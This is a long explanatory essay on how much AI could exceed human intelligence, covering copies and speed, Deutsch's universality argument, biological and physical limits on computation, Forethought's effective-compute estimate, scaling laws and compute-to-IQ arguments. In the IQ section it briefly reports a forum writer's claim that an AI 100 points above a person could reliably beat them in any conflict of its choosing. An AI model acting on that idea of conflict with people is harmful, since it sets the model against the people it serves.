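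Others in the discussion replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said the first experiments involved making the material, attaching a few wires and measuring it at low temperature. Those experiments earned a Nobel Prize. Some years later, a publishable result required stacking graphene and boron nitride in exact positions, attaching wires at specific points and then destroying the base underneath. The commenter's theory also seems to imply that science would keep its present pace if we cut it back to its size in the 1700s, and the graphene researcher doubted that.

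In the equation, the first explanation is about λ and the second is about β. Both fit a falling number of discoveries per scientist, so they are hard to tell apart in historical data. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to run more copies, because a larger workforce may still help a great deal if the remaining discoveries are difficult, but not if scientists mostly duplicate each other's work.

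AI copies may also waste less effort than people do, or more. Bostrom points out that a copy starts with everything the original knows, whereas a human child starts out helpless. A billion copies could pool their memories every hour, so that each knew what any of them had learned, and copies with the same goal would avoid many of the conflicts that slow down human organisations. All of this would raise λ. But *Superintelligence 5* notes that groups of people benefit from having different knowledge and approaches. Identical copies are likely to have the same idea at the same time and overlook the same mistake. Their owner could give them different training or instructions, but it is unclear how much this would help.

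Extra speed avoids the problem. A research team that did everything fifty times as fast, including its experiments, would at first make progress fifty times as fast, whatever the value of λ. At λ = 1/2, matching that pace would take 2,500 copies of the team working at normal speed.

The standard equation above also implies that, for any value of λ, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrates this with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If the equation were right, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, which seems right.

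His alternative divides research into many tasks, all of which a project needs. AI can do a share α of them, and people have to do the rest. If AI could do its share instantly and for free, research output would still be at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what people produce alone. The number σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, the formula gives a maximum of about six times the human output, however many copies there are. At 90% of the tasks the maximum is about 370 times. More copies only bring output closer to the maximum, and raising it takes AI that can do tasks it couldn't do before.

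"Ten million copies" has a clear meaning, and if we know how a particular job divides up, we can work out what the copies would achieve on it. But it doesn't follow that they would be "ten million times smarter".

### Thinking better

If a machine does in one hour what would take a person fifty, that fifty-fold advantage measures speed. If a person could never do the work, there is no human time to compare with the machine's. So we can't say how many times better than a person's the machine's quality of thinking is, unless someone finds a ratio scale for quality. Quality could still make the largest difference of the three, so it matters whether quality above the human level is possible.

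The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, thinks there isn't. People, in his view, are *universal explainers*, meaning that they can in principle understand and create any explanation that any other mind could. He set out the argument in *David Deutsch*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. It goes roughly like this:

1. The brain can run any program that any computer can run, given enough time and memory.
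2. The only limits that hardware puts on our thinking are therefore limits of speed and memory.
3. People can extend both with the same technology that would make an AI fast.
4. So there is no kind of explanation that an AI could reach and people, with that technology, could not.

The astronomer Martin Rees is among those who disagree. As Deutsch describes Rees's view, just as apes can't comprehend quantum mechanics, there may be a theory that aliens can comprehend because their brains have special equipment for it, and that we can't, however much hardware we attach to ours. Deutsch answers that special equipment in a brain can only be another computer. It exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device that produced the same signals would do the same job. By the same argument, he says, someone born without whatever part of the brain love depends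 on could have a replacement fitted.

The first step relies on a result Alan Turing published in 1936. He described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. He proved that one such machine, with the right instructions on its tape, could do the work of any other. A person with a pencil can follow the rules too, so a person could compute by hand anything a computer can, given enough time and paper.

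A machine could carry out reasoning that would take a person far longer than a lifetime. If an AI found a proof in 10¹⁵ elementary steps, a person doing one step every second, without sleeping, would need about 32 million years to repeat them. David Deutsch accepts this kind of limit. He gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, and says that many instances would take us longer than the age of the universe. A participant in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argued that such limits amount to a difference in quality. He wrote that "there's no jump to universality because there is no jump to infinity." In his view, a truly universal machine has infinite memory, while people and AIs both have finite memory, which limits the concepts a mind can hold.

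Deutsch would reply that we can add memory. But that would compare an AI with a person who has a large computer attached to his brain, and most people who ask whether AI will surpass us mean people as they are now. Patel also doubted that anyone could expand the brain's speed and memory so easily.

Carrying out a computation is also different from understanding it. The person with the pencil could work through all 10¹⁵ steps of the proof and still have no idea why the theorem is true. Deutsch could say that understanding is just another program that the brain could also run. That may be right, but then what a person can understand depends on which programs their mind has or can acquire, and Turing's result doesn't settle that.

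Patel asked Deutsch about Americans who can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a deposit slip, and who made up more than a fifth of adults in a survey Patel cited. Deutsch said that with numbers that large the cause must be software, by which he meant culture and upbringing more than a lack of effort. He added that one could in principle program an ape with a fully human intellect by rearranging its neurons in great detail. If so, an ape's hardware is already good enough for quantum mechanics, yet apes know no physics and no amount of teaching would give them any. So a creature whose hardware could run a better program can still be far less intelligent than someone who has that program. In the same way, an AI could be far more intelligent than us even if our brains could in principle run its program.

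Deutsch can rule this out only if the human program is already the best kind there is, and he believes it is. In his view, a mind either has creativity or lacks it, and people have it. Patel challenged this with the example of a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping onto the handle, which looks like a small amount of creativity. Deutsch thinks the cat is only running a very sophisticated program from its genes that can also handle situations no cat has met before. He says telling a story round a campfire takes less sophisticated programming but is creative, and no animal can do it.

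The claim has a precedent in computing. Below a certain threshold a calculating device can do only some computations, and above it every device can do the same ones, so there is no higher level to reach. Deutsch thinks explanation has a similar threshold. Turing could prove his theorem because he had an exact definition of computing, but nobody has an equally exact definition of explaining, so the threshold for explanation remains a conjecture.

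Patel also said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of 0.8, about what one gets by testing the same people on two different days. He took this as a sign that people's hardware differs. Deutsch suggested that adults might unknowingly treat children differently because of some trait that twins share and researchers haven't identified. Patel's explanation seems simpler, but it doesn't refute universality, because the inherited differences could be in speed and memory, which Deutsch's argument allows for.

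Even if Deutsch is right, a machine with the human program, a vast memory and 10,000 times our speed would greatly exceed the best human minds in practically every field, at least until people added the same hardware to themselves. His argument would rule out only explanations that no person could ever follow, even with unlimited help.

### Chimpanzees, whales and the limits of neurons

Those who expect machines to surpass people in the quality of their thinking usually start by comparing humans with chimpanzees. In a short 2009 essay, also called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that humanity owes its dominant position to its brains rather than to strong muscles or sharp teeth. His later book adds that our brains are only about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's. If such a small change in size and wiring took us from termite-fishing to spaceflight, he argues, the far greater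 changes possible in machines will probably have even more profound consequences. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the same comparison.

At least once, a modest change in a brain produced abilities that the earlier animal lacked entirely, so intelligence can differ in quality as well as speed. Anyone who thinks these differences in quality stop at human level needs to explain why.

But comparing chimpanzees with humans gives only two data points, which fit almost any curve. Ability may keep rising steeply as brains improve. Or our ancestors may have crossed a one-time threshold, perhaps when they acquired language, much as water turns to steam at 100°C but doesn't go through a similar change at 200°C. The second possibility is close to Deutsch's view, but the comparison can't show which is right.

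Other animals show how unreliable the extrapolation is. A sperm whale's brain is five times the size of ours. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* points out that a cow's brain is more than a hundred times the size of a mouse's, but the cow is no smarter. Much of a large brain is used to control a large body. Primates have an unusual advantage because their neurons stay almost the same size in larger brains, and so remain densely packed. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

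It is also unclear how much of the gap between us and chimpanzees comes from individual brains. A person growing up alone would invent very little, and most of what makes us look clever is the work of earlier generations. Bostrom replies that even isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, who take little part in any larger collective mind, have skills far beyond those of other animals. That is a fair point, but hunter-gatherers also learn from their elders, so it remains unclear how much of the remaining difference comes from individual brains and how much from inherited knowledge.

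The biological constraints on brains are a better reason to expect that machines could surpass us. AISafety.info notes that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, while an AI can fill a warehouse. Energy is another constraint. According to Scientific American, the brain makes up 2% of our body weight but uses 20% of our energy at rest, and 65% in newborns. The cortex uses most of its energy for communication. A nerve fibre that is twice as thick uses twice the energy but carries signals only about 40% faster.

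Signals in nerves travel at 120 metres a second or less, while light covers 300 million metres a second. Signal speed limits how large a brain can be if its parts are to work closely together. If a signal must cross the brain and return within a hundredth of a second, a biological brain can be at most 60 centimetres across. An electronic one that communicated by light could be 1,500 kilometres across.

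Evolution also can't get round these limits by making neurons much smaller. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that nerve fibres become too noisy to work at a width of 150 to 200 nanometres, because the tiny valves that produce the signal sometimes open by accident. The thinnest fibres in the brain probably already misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than a hundred times a second. Laughlin concludes that the cortex is close to the physical limit for neurons of this kind, although he expects diminishing returns from further growth rather than a hard stop.

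The biologist Gerhard Roth found that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals use the same basic circuits for vision, smell and navigation, which suggests that evolution has little left to improve in them. This is a limit on what one can build from neurons, not on intelligence itself. Evolution also has to modify the parts it already has, while engineers can start again with different ones. Computers have neither of these limits, though they have physical limits of their own.

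It is uncertain how much ability a machine would gain by escaping these constraints. Some evidence suggests that better connections help. In 2009, Martijn van den Heuvel and his colleagues found that people whose brain areas communicate by shorter routes tend to have higher IQs, and another group found that people with faster and more direct communication had better working memory, the ability to keep several things in mind at once. The second group tested only 29 people, and both results are correlations within the narrow human range. Bostrom suggests that a mind whose working memory held many more than our four or five items might immediately grasp relationships that we have to work out slowly on paper. That would be an improvement in quality on any reasonable view, but nobody knows how to estimate its size.

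### Turning one form into another

Bostrom doesn't think it matters much which form comes first, because any of them could eventually build the other two, though each is best at different tasks. A very fast mind could spend a thousand years of its own time designing a better one, and a large enough group could do as much work, provided they are capable of finding the design at all.

Forecasts usually combine the three. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* considers how far AI could improve through better software, starting with 30,000 AIs that match top human experts and think 30 times as fast as humans. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a million-fold gain might mean a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. That would make 30 million AIs thinking at 120 times human speed. At λ = 1/2, the additional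 copies and speed would make research about 126 times as fast, not counting any improvement in quality.

The forecast describes quality by comparing gaps in ability. The gap between the top human expert and one of these AIs would be about three times the gap between a median expert and the top one. The forecasters have little confidence in the specific numbers. But the comparison needs only an interval scale, so it could be true even if "ten million times smarter" has no meaning.

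## How much computation does physics allow?

Running an AI faster or running more copies of it takes more computation, so any limit on computation would also limit how far speed and numbers could take AI beyond us. Physics sets such limits, but most are so remote that how close engineers could ever get to them matters more than the limits themselves.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer can't erase information for free. Erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least this much heat:

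E = k_B T ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure. One joule, the energy a one-watt bulb uses in a second, is therefore enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

The limit exists because the laws of motion never merge two different states into one. If a machine resets a memory cell to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1, the difference between the two cases has to survive somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. Experimenters have come close to the minimum heat when erasing a bit stored in a tiny particle held by laser light, according to *Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025).

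Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate loses information because three of its four possible pairs of inputs give the output 0, but a NOT gate doesn't. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any computation using only operations that lose no information, which can be run backwards. Such *reversible computing* requires no minimum energy per operation, but it takes extra time and memory, and the machine would still have to use energy to erase its errors. Cooling an ordinary computer also lowers the minimum energy needed to erase information, though in room-temperature surroundings the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the cooling saved.

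How far today's hardware is from the physical limit depends on whether one counts only the bits in the output or all the bits erased in computing it. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) estimates that a language model uses about 1.8 joules to produce a token, which is a word or part of one. That is nearly twenty orders of magnitude above Landauer's minimum for the 12 bits the paper assigns to a token. But that minimum leaves out the computation needed to produce the token, which by the paper's figures takes about 10¹² arithmetic operations. If each operation erased ten bits, the minimum would be 3 × 10⁻⁸ joules, and the gap would be a little under eight orders of magnitude.

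Transistors can't close most of that gap. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient CMOS chips could become. A transistor that used only Landauer's minimum would be unreliable, and making it reliable probably takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. Multiplying two four-bit numbers requires switching at least 30 transistors, and perhaps 3,000 including the control circuits. A modern chip also contains kilometres of wire, and charging the wires now seems to use more energy than switching the transistors.

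Their best estimate of the maximum was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times better than the chips of the time. This estimate is very uncertain, since their range for the switching alone runs from 3 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) lists a peak of about 4 × 10¹³ for Nvidia's 2024 B200 chip, which would leave room for roughly a 120-fold improvement.

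### The ultimate laptop

A reversible computer would escape Landauer's limit, but it still couldn't run infinitely fast. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, considered an isolated system whose average energy is E above the lowest it can have. They proved that the system needs at least this long to change into a state that is fully distinguishable from the one before:

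t = h / 4E

Here h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A system that only flips back and forth between two states can reach this speed. A system that passes through a long series of different states, as most computations do, can reach only half this speed, or 2E/h changes per second. An extra joule therefore adds at most 3 × 10³³ operations per second to any computer. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor then runs more slowly.

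Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in the 1960s, usually given as mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for a kilogram of matter. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics, so Margolus and Levitin's proof is more reliable, though the two numbers are close.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd used their result to describe the best computer that could weigh one kilogram and fill one litre. By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Using the faster, back-and-forth rate, Lloyd calculated that if all of that energy went into computing, this "ultimate laptop" would do 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 10³¹ bits of memory. Sharma puts all the AI computing in the world in 2024 at between 2 × 10²¹ and 11 × 10²¹ operations per second, so one such laptop would be faster by about 29 orders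 of magnitude.

Nobody is going to build such a computer, because its matter would have to turn into radiation at about 600 million kelvin. Lloyd compares the contents of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. The computer would also have to get rid of its errors as heat. Even with only one error in ten billion operations, the power flowing through it would be 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun.

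Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is lower. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and changed it 10¹⁵ times a second, the machine would do 10⁴⁰ operations per second, still about 18 orders of magnitude more than all the AI computing of 2024. Small quantum computers store bits on single nuclei and atoms, but no one knows how to control a kilogram of them. Reading out just 10²³ of the bits, one after another at a trillion a second, would take thousands of years.

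### Why size costs time

A larger computer can hold more processors, but its signals have to travel further. Ho and colleagues note that light travels only 16 centimetres during one tick of an Nvidia H100 chip's clock. A signal sent straight through the Earth would take about 43 milliseconds, or 78 million ticks. The ultimate laptop has the same problem, because each of its bits could flip about ten billion times while light crossed the machine.

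The delay matters more the faster a mind thinks. A signal through the Earth would seem to take five days to a mind running at ten million times human speed, and a signal across the Earth's orbit, which takes 17 minutes, would seem to take over 300 years. A very fast mind therefore has to be small, and a planet-sized computer would work more like a civilisation of separate minds than a single mind.

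Dan Roberts, a physicist writing for the investment firm Sequoia Capital, calculated in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion* that about 10³⁷ AI chips in one place would collapse into a black hole under their own weight. By his figures for the servers, they would weigh as much as 80 million Suns. He concludes that computation can't be unbounded and that self-improvement has to stop somewhere. That is true, but it only refutes the idea that AI will become infinitely powerful. Roberts thinks physical limits probably don't matter in practice to people who see AI as a technology, even an incredibly transformative one.

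### What holds AI back today

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes limits on Landauer's scale as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware", and Lloyd's limits are further away still. The time light takes to travel already causes problems for chip designers, but the largest physical burden on today's machines is moving data. By Ho and colleagues' figures, fetching a 16-bit number from memory takes about 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic on it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the gap at about three orders of magnitude, based on an older generation of chips, and reports that it hasn't narrowed as fast as the chips' logic has improved. A language model has to read its stored numbers from memory repeatedly as it writes, so the processors spend much of their time waiting.

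Electricity is a more familiar worry. The same paper cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. Sharma nevertheless argues that energy isn't holding AI back, since data centres used only about 0.24% of the world's energy in 2024. If we put all the world's energy into AI, at a realistic 10¹² operations per joule, we could run the equivalent of two billion human brains, give or take a factor of ten.

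Litowitz and colleagues similarly conclude that the shortage in 2024 was of hardware. But both calculations cover only the energy that exists. A company that wants to open a data centre next year also needs a power station and a grid connection in the right place, and may have to wait for them.

### Forethought's estimate

Forecasters combine these limits by measuring them in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra chips. Gains in software and hardware multiply, so their orders of magnitude can be added.

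Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) applies the idea to software, chip technology and chip production. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, called the paper a "rough research note" and warned that it was less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. The group also left out human obstacles such as regulation, and noted that diminishing returns could slow progress long before AI reached the physical limits.

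| What improves | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12, possibly more | 12 |
| Chip technology, up to Landauer's limit | about 6 | 18 |
| Chip production, with energy captured on Earth | about 5 | 23 |
| Chip production, with all the Sun's output | about 9 more | 32 |

**Chip technology.** Chips of the present kind account for only about two of the six orders of magnitude, based on Ho and colleagues' 200-fold estimate. For the rest, Forethought reasons that an operation on two eight-bit numbers loses eight bits, because it produces only one eight-bit number. It rounds this loss up to ten bits to cover the intermediate steps. Landauer's limit then allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, which is 6.5 orders of magnitude more than the 10¹³ or so that today's chips manage.

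This assumes that every erasure uses the minimum possible energy. If reliable switching takes 10 to 100 times as much, as Ho and colleagues think, one or two of those orders of magnitude disappear. Reversible computing could recover them and go further, if anyone can make it practical.

**Chip production.** Forethought measures chip production by the energy the chips would use. It estimated that AI used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could raise the total electricity supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these would allow a 300,000-fold increase, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's light would multiply that by another billion.

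The hundredfold rise already looks too generous in some places. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that AI used 1.6% of American electricity in 2024, and a hundred times that would exceed the whole supply. But an error of one order of magnitude hardly matters in a total of 23 orders of magnitude, and the Sun's output is well known. As a limit, this is the firmest part of the estimate, regardless of how likely we are to build so much or how long expansion into space would take.

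**Software.** The largest figure in the table is also the least certain. Its derivation has four steps:

1. Over a lifetime of learning, a human brain does about 10²⁴ operations. This fits a brain that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for some 30 years.
2. Training GPT-6, which didn't exist when Forethought was writing, would take 10²⁹ operations if the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 was as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4.
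3. If each operation in GPT-6 was as useful as one in a brain, the model would have needed 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does. Better software could therefore save at least five orders of magnitude.
4. The brain isn't the best possible learner either, and improving on it could save another 4 to 10. This gives a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

The reasons for the fourth step are that people spend little of their lives in focused study, much of their learning material is poor, and a brain gets very little experience for its size. Evolution also improved the brain through blind search, and the brain had to stay alive throughout.

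The third step compares two guesses. Sharma estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. At the top of that range, a lifetime of learning would take 10²⁶ operations, which removes two of the five orders of magnitude. Forethought extrapolated its figure for GPT-6 from the names of OpenAI's products. Forethought also concedes that an operation in GPT-6 might be more or less useful than one in a brain.

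The fourth step is weaker still. It comes from the forecast discussed earlier, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which added up several possible improvements to the brain. It got an upper limit of 12 orders of magnitude and cut this to 10, partly to allow for possible double counting. A reader redid the addition and got 14. Tom Davidson, a co-author, agreed that 14 was the correct sum but kept 10 in his main results. The estimate is therefore mostly a judgement, and using 14 instead of 10 would raise the midpoint of Forethought's range from 12 to 14.

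Past progress doesn't provide much of a check. Epoch AI has not confidently identified a gain in training efficiency much above two orders of magnitude. But as the same reader pointed out, that research measures how little computation is now needed to match an old model such as GPT-2. There may be more room to improve what a fixed amount of computation can achieve. Davidson accepted this and said he knew of no data on it.

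Another reader objected that the forecast counts data as software. Much of AI's recent progress came from training on text that already existed, and adding researchers, human or AI, won't uncover another supply as large as the internet. Davidson called the neglect of data one of the biggest weaknesses of his model and of most thinking about an intelligence explosion. He suggested that AI could write its own training data for the skills it most needed. Forethought later published an article whose author examined whether a data shortage could stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating, and doubted that it would. Even if he is right, we still don't know whether software can improve by nine orders of magnitude or fifteen.

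### Why better software can't help forever

Software is the only part of the estimate whose number isn't based on a law of physics. J. Storrs Hall, writing for the Foresight Institute, which promotes research on advanced technologies, argued that there must still be some limit.

Hall starts from John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, in effect running an AI program by hand. Hall guesses that the man would be a quadrillion (10¹⁵) times slower than a computer fast enough to keep up with a person. Now suppose the program keeps rewriting itself to be more efficient, while the man works at the same speed. If the program could improve without limit, the room would eventually hold a conversation in real time, or faster. Hall thinks this is clearly impossible, so he concludes that there must be a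 maximum amount of intelligence one can get from each operation.

Hall allows the man more cards, but he couldn't have one for every possible conversation. There are about 10¹⁴⁸ possible messages of 100 characters in a 30-letter alphabet, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. With any number of cards that could exist, he would have to work out most replies instead of looking them up.

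For some problems, we know the minimum amount of computation required. No method that works by comparing pairs can guarantee to sort a million items with fewer than about 18.5 million comparisons, and a method from the 1940s never needs more than 19 million, so there is almost no room for improvement. Nobody knows the minimum for writing a novel or designing a drug, so Hall's argument shows that software efficiency has a limit but not where it is. His quadrillion does give a rough upper bound, because a program 15 orders of magnitude more efficient than the human one would let the room converse at normal speed. Davidson and his co-author estimate that software could be 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain. That is within the bound, although their estimate is about learning and Hall's argument is about running a program that has already learned.

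### Fifty times and ten million times

Fifty times more effective compute is 1.7 orders of magnitude, which ordinary chips alone could supply if Ho and colleagues are right. Ten million times more is seven orders. That is less than the nine at the bottom of Forethought's range for software, which doesn't count better chips or more of them. If the brain does a hundred times as much computation as Forethought assumed, the bottom of the range falls to exactly seven.

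But effective compute is an input, and treating more of it as more intelligence requires a further assumption. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* makes this point about an earlier model of Davidson's. A developer with ten million times as much effective compute could train a better AI, but we can't determine how much better from the laws of physics.

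## How much ability does more computation buy?

Researchers have studied the link between computation and ability most closely in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train a language model by having it repeatedly guess the next word in an enormous amount of text and adjusting it to make the right words slightly more likely. The model's *test loss* is its error on text that wasn't used in training.

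In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that this error falls very regularly as developers use more computing power, or *compute*, in training. Their rule is one of the *scaling laws*:

loss = k × C^(−0.05)

Here C is the compute and k is a constant. Multiplying C by ten multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. The first tenfold increase therefore removes about 11% of the loss, and the next removes about 11% of what is left but takes ten times as much compute.

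In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Toby Ord draws attention to how poor a bargain this is. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much, and OpenAI's chart shows just such a fall, from 6 to 3. Halving it again would take another factor of a million. Ord told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that with the halving after that "probably it's game over". The same formula gives the effect of other multiples:

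| Compute multiplied by | Share of the loss that remains | Loss, starting from 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 2.7 |
| 50 | 82% | 2.5 |
| 1 million | 50% | 1.5 |
| 10 million | 45% | 1.3 |

Ten million times the compute would cut this error by a little more than half. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, and by that measure the model would become about 2.2 times as accurate.

The size of the gain depends on the scale used to measure it, as it did with test scores. A loss of L means that the model typically gave the right word a probability of e^(−L), which is about 1 in 400 at a loss of 6 and about 1 in 20 at a loss of 3. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 therefore makes the right word about twenty times as likely.

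The loss can't fall to zero, because most sentences could reasonably continue in several ways and even a perfect predictor would often guess wrong. In 2022 the Chinchilla study, by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, estimated that the loss on their text could not go below about 1.7. OpenAI used different text, so the figure doesn't carry over exactly, but the last rows of the table may describe a loss that no model can reach. Ord notes that the curve in the Chinchilla study bends towards worse returns, as it would if the loss had a floor. This floor limits only how well a model can guess the next word, so a model that reached it could still get better at other things, such as checking its own work.

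Better software helps, but it doesn't change the exponent relating loss to compute. Ord cites Epoch AI's estimates that training compute was growing fourfold a year, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Together they multiply effective compute by 12 each year, and at that pace a millionfold increase takes five and a half years. Progress can therefore be fast even when it requires enormous increases in compute. Training on more text also has steeply diminishing returns, since halving the loss that way takes about 2,000 times as much text.

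### What a small fall in error can do

GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. By OpenAI's formula, each step should have lowered the loss by only 19%. Yet Ord agrees with most users that each step was a very noticeable improvement.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose a task consists of many steps and a single wrong step ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can finish half the time has

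H = ln(1/2) / ln(p)

steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to answer pessimism about scaling. A model that gets 99% of steps right can manage about 69 steps. At 99.9% it can manage 693, and at 99.99% about 6,900. The last improvement is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it makes the tasks ten times as long.

Real models don't follow the formula exactly. The paper's experiments found that their accuracy changes over the course of a long task, and they can sometimes correct their own mistakes. The formula also leaves out how much compute the extra accuracy takes. If each further 9 of accuracy (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) took a million times the compute, the length of the tasks models could complete would still grow very slowly with compute.

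Whether the price is worth paying depends on the value of longer tasks. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, from February 2026, a reader raised with Ord an argument he attributed to OpenAI, that the value of AI's work is rising exponentially along with its cost. If a two-hour task is worth exactly twice as much as a one-hour task but costs more than twice as much, value won't keep up with cost. The reader found it implausible that value would only double, but he had no evidence and was asking for some. Ord had already acknowledged in his essay that financial returns might grow much faster than the technical measures.

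GPT-4.5, the next model after GPT-4, used ten times as much compute, but on the podcast Ord described press reports that OpenAI had been unhappy with the results. He thought progress had fallen below its earlier trend, though he said this was hard to measure and that others disagreed. The formula predicts that ten times the compute will reduce loss by only 11%, so a modest improvement can be consistent with the scaling law.

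Developers then put more compute into *inference*, the work a model does each time someone uses it. A model can draft an answer, criticise it and try again, which often makes the answer much better. But developers pay for training once, and for inference every time someone asks a question. Ord calculates that if developers used inference in place of a 10,000-fold increase in training compute, each use would cost 10,000 times as much. An AI worker that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000 an hour.

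AI has done remarkable work so far despite the steep increases in computation it needs. In a 2026 post on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years. Terence Tao, whom Smith calls the greatest living mathematician, used AI to help him understand the solution. Someone who looked only at the loss would probably not have predicted this, so the reply to Ord is right that small falls in error can go with large gains in ability. It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from compute, because developers had also changed how they trained their models and how long they let them think. Smith adds that daily life, employment and productivity have changed much less than AI's results in mathematics would suggest.

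### Intelligence as a logarithm

In 2026 a contributor to an online forum tried to convert compute into IQ points. The argument has four steps:

1. AI's score on a typical test rises from 10% to 90% in about a year.
2. Effective compute grows about tenfold in that time.
3. On some IQ tests, a person's chance of answering a typical question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points.
4. So ten times the effective compute is worth about 50 IQ points.

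On this estimate, fifty times the compute would add 85 IQ points and ten million times would add 350. Going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 orders of magnitude more compute and about nine orders of magnitude more training data. The writer guesses that the whole solar system couldn't support an IQ much above 2,000. The machine with an IQ of 10,000 that Masayoshi Son predicted would take 198 orders of magnitude more compute, far more than any estimate of the physical limits allows.

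The writer calls the figure of 50 rough and thinks the true one could be anywhere from 25 to 100, so ten million times the compute would add between 175 and 700 points. A project that tests AI models on IQ questions kept off the internet provides a more direct measurement. The models' scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. At that rate, ten million times the compute would add only 105 to 140 points. The writer treats this as a lower bound, because AI's uneven abilities hold down its total score.

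The comparison between the two kinds of test is the weakest part of the argument. AI benchmarks and IQ tests use different questions, so it isn't clear that going from 10% to 90% on one is the same size of improvement as on the other. A reader also objected that the curves for AI tests get their shape from how the tests are designed. Nobody publishes a test that AI can already pass, and designers choose questions hard enough that AI won't pass for a while, so the curves might look much the same however fast AI was improving. The IQ data cover scores from about 70 to 145, which is a narrow range on which to base a claim about an IQ of 1,000.

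Even if intelligence grows only with the logarithm of compute, that growth could matter enormously. Going from a 10% to a 90% chance of success raises the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase. In this model, every tenfold increase in compute raises the odds by that much on a typical question. The writer therefore thinks that an AI 100 points above a person, far short of an IQ of 1,000, could reliably beat them in any conflict where it could choose the terms.

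### Games with a perfect score

In most fields nobody knows how well the best possible mind would do, but in some board games a computer can work out perfect play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) uses one such game, Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. The program MoHex can play it perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

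Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, which teaches a program a game by having it play itself. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training, had them play one another, and gave each an Elo rating on a scale where perfect play is zero.

On every board size, the best rating for a given amount of compute followed the same pattern. With too little compute, the programs played at random. Past a certain point, every tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points, and a program with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two games in three. Ratings stopped rising once the programs reached perfect play. The best programs did as well as MoHex.

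The winning rate is the same as in a simple game where two players draw random numbers and the highest number wins. A player who draws twice as many numbers as the other will win two times in three. Jones wondered whether a Hex program in effect has a pool of strategies that grows with its compute, but he said the match should be considered a coincidence until someone tests it on other games. He also looked for sudden jumps in ability, which might have meant that a program had hit on some key insight, and found none.

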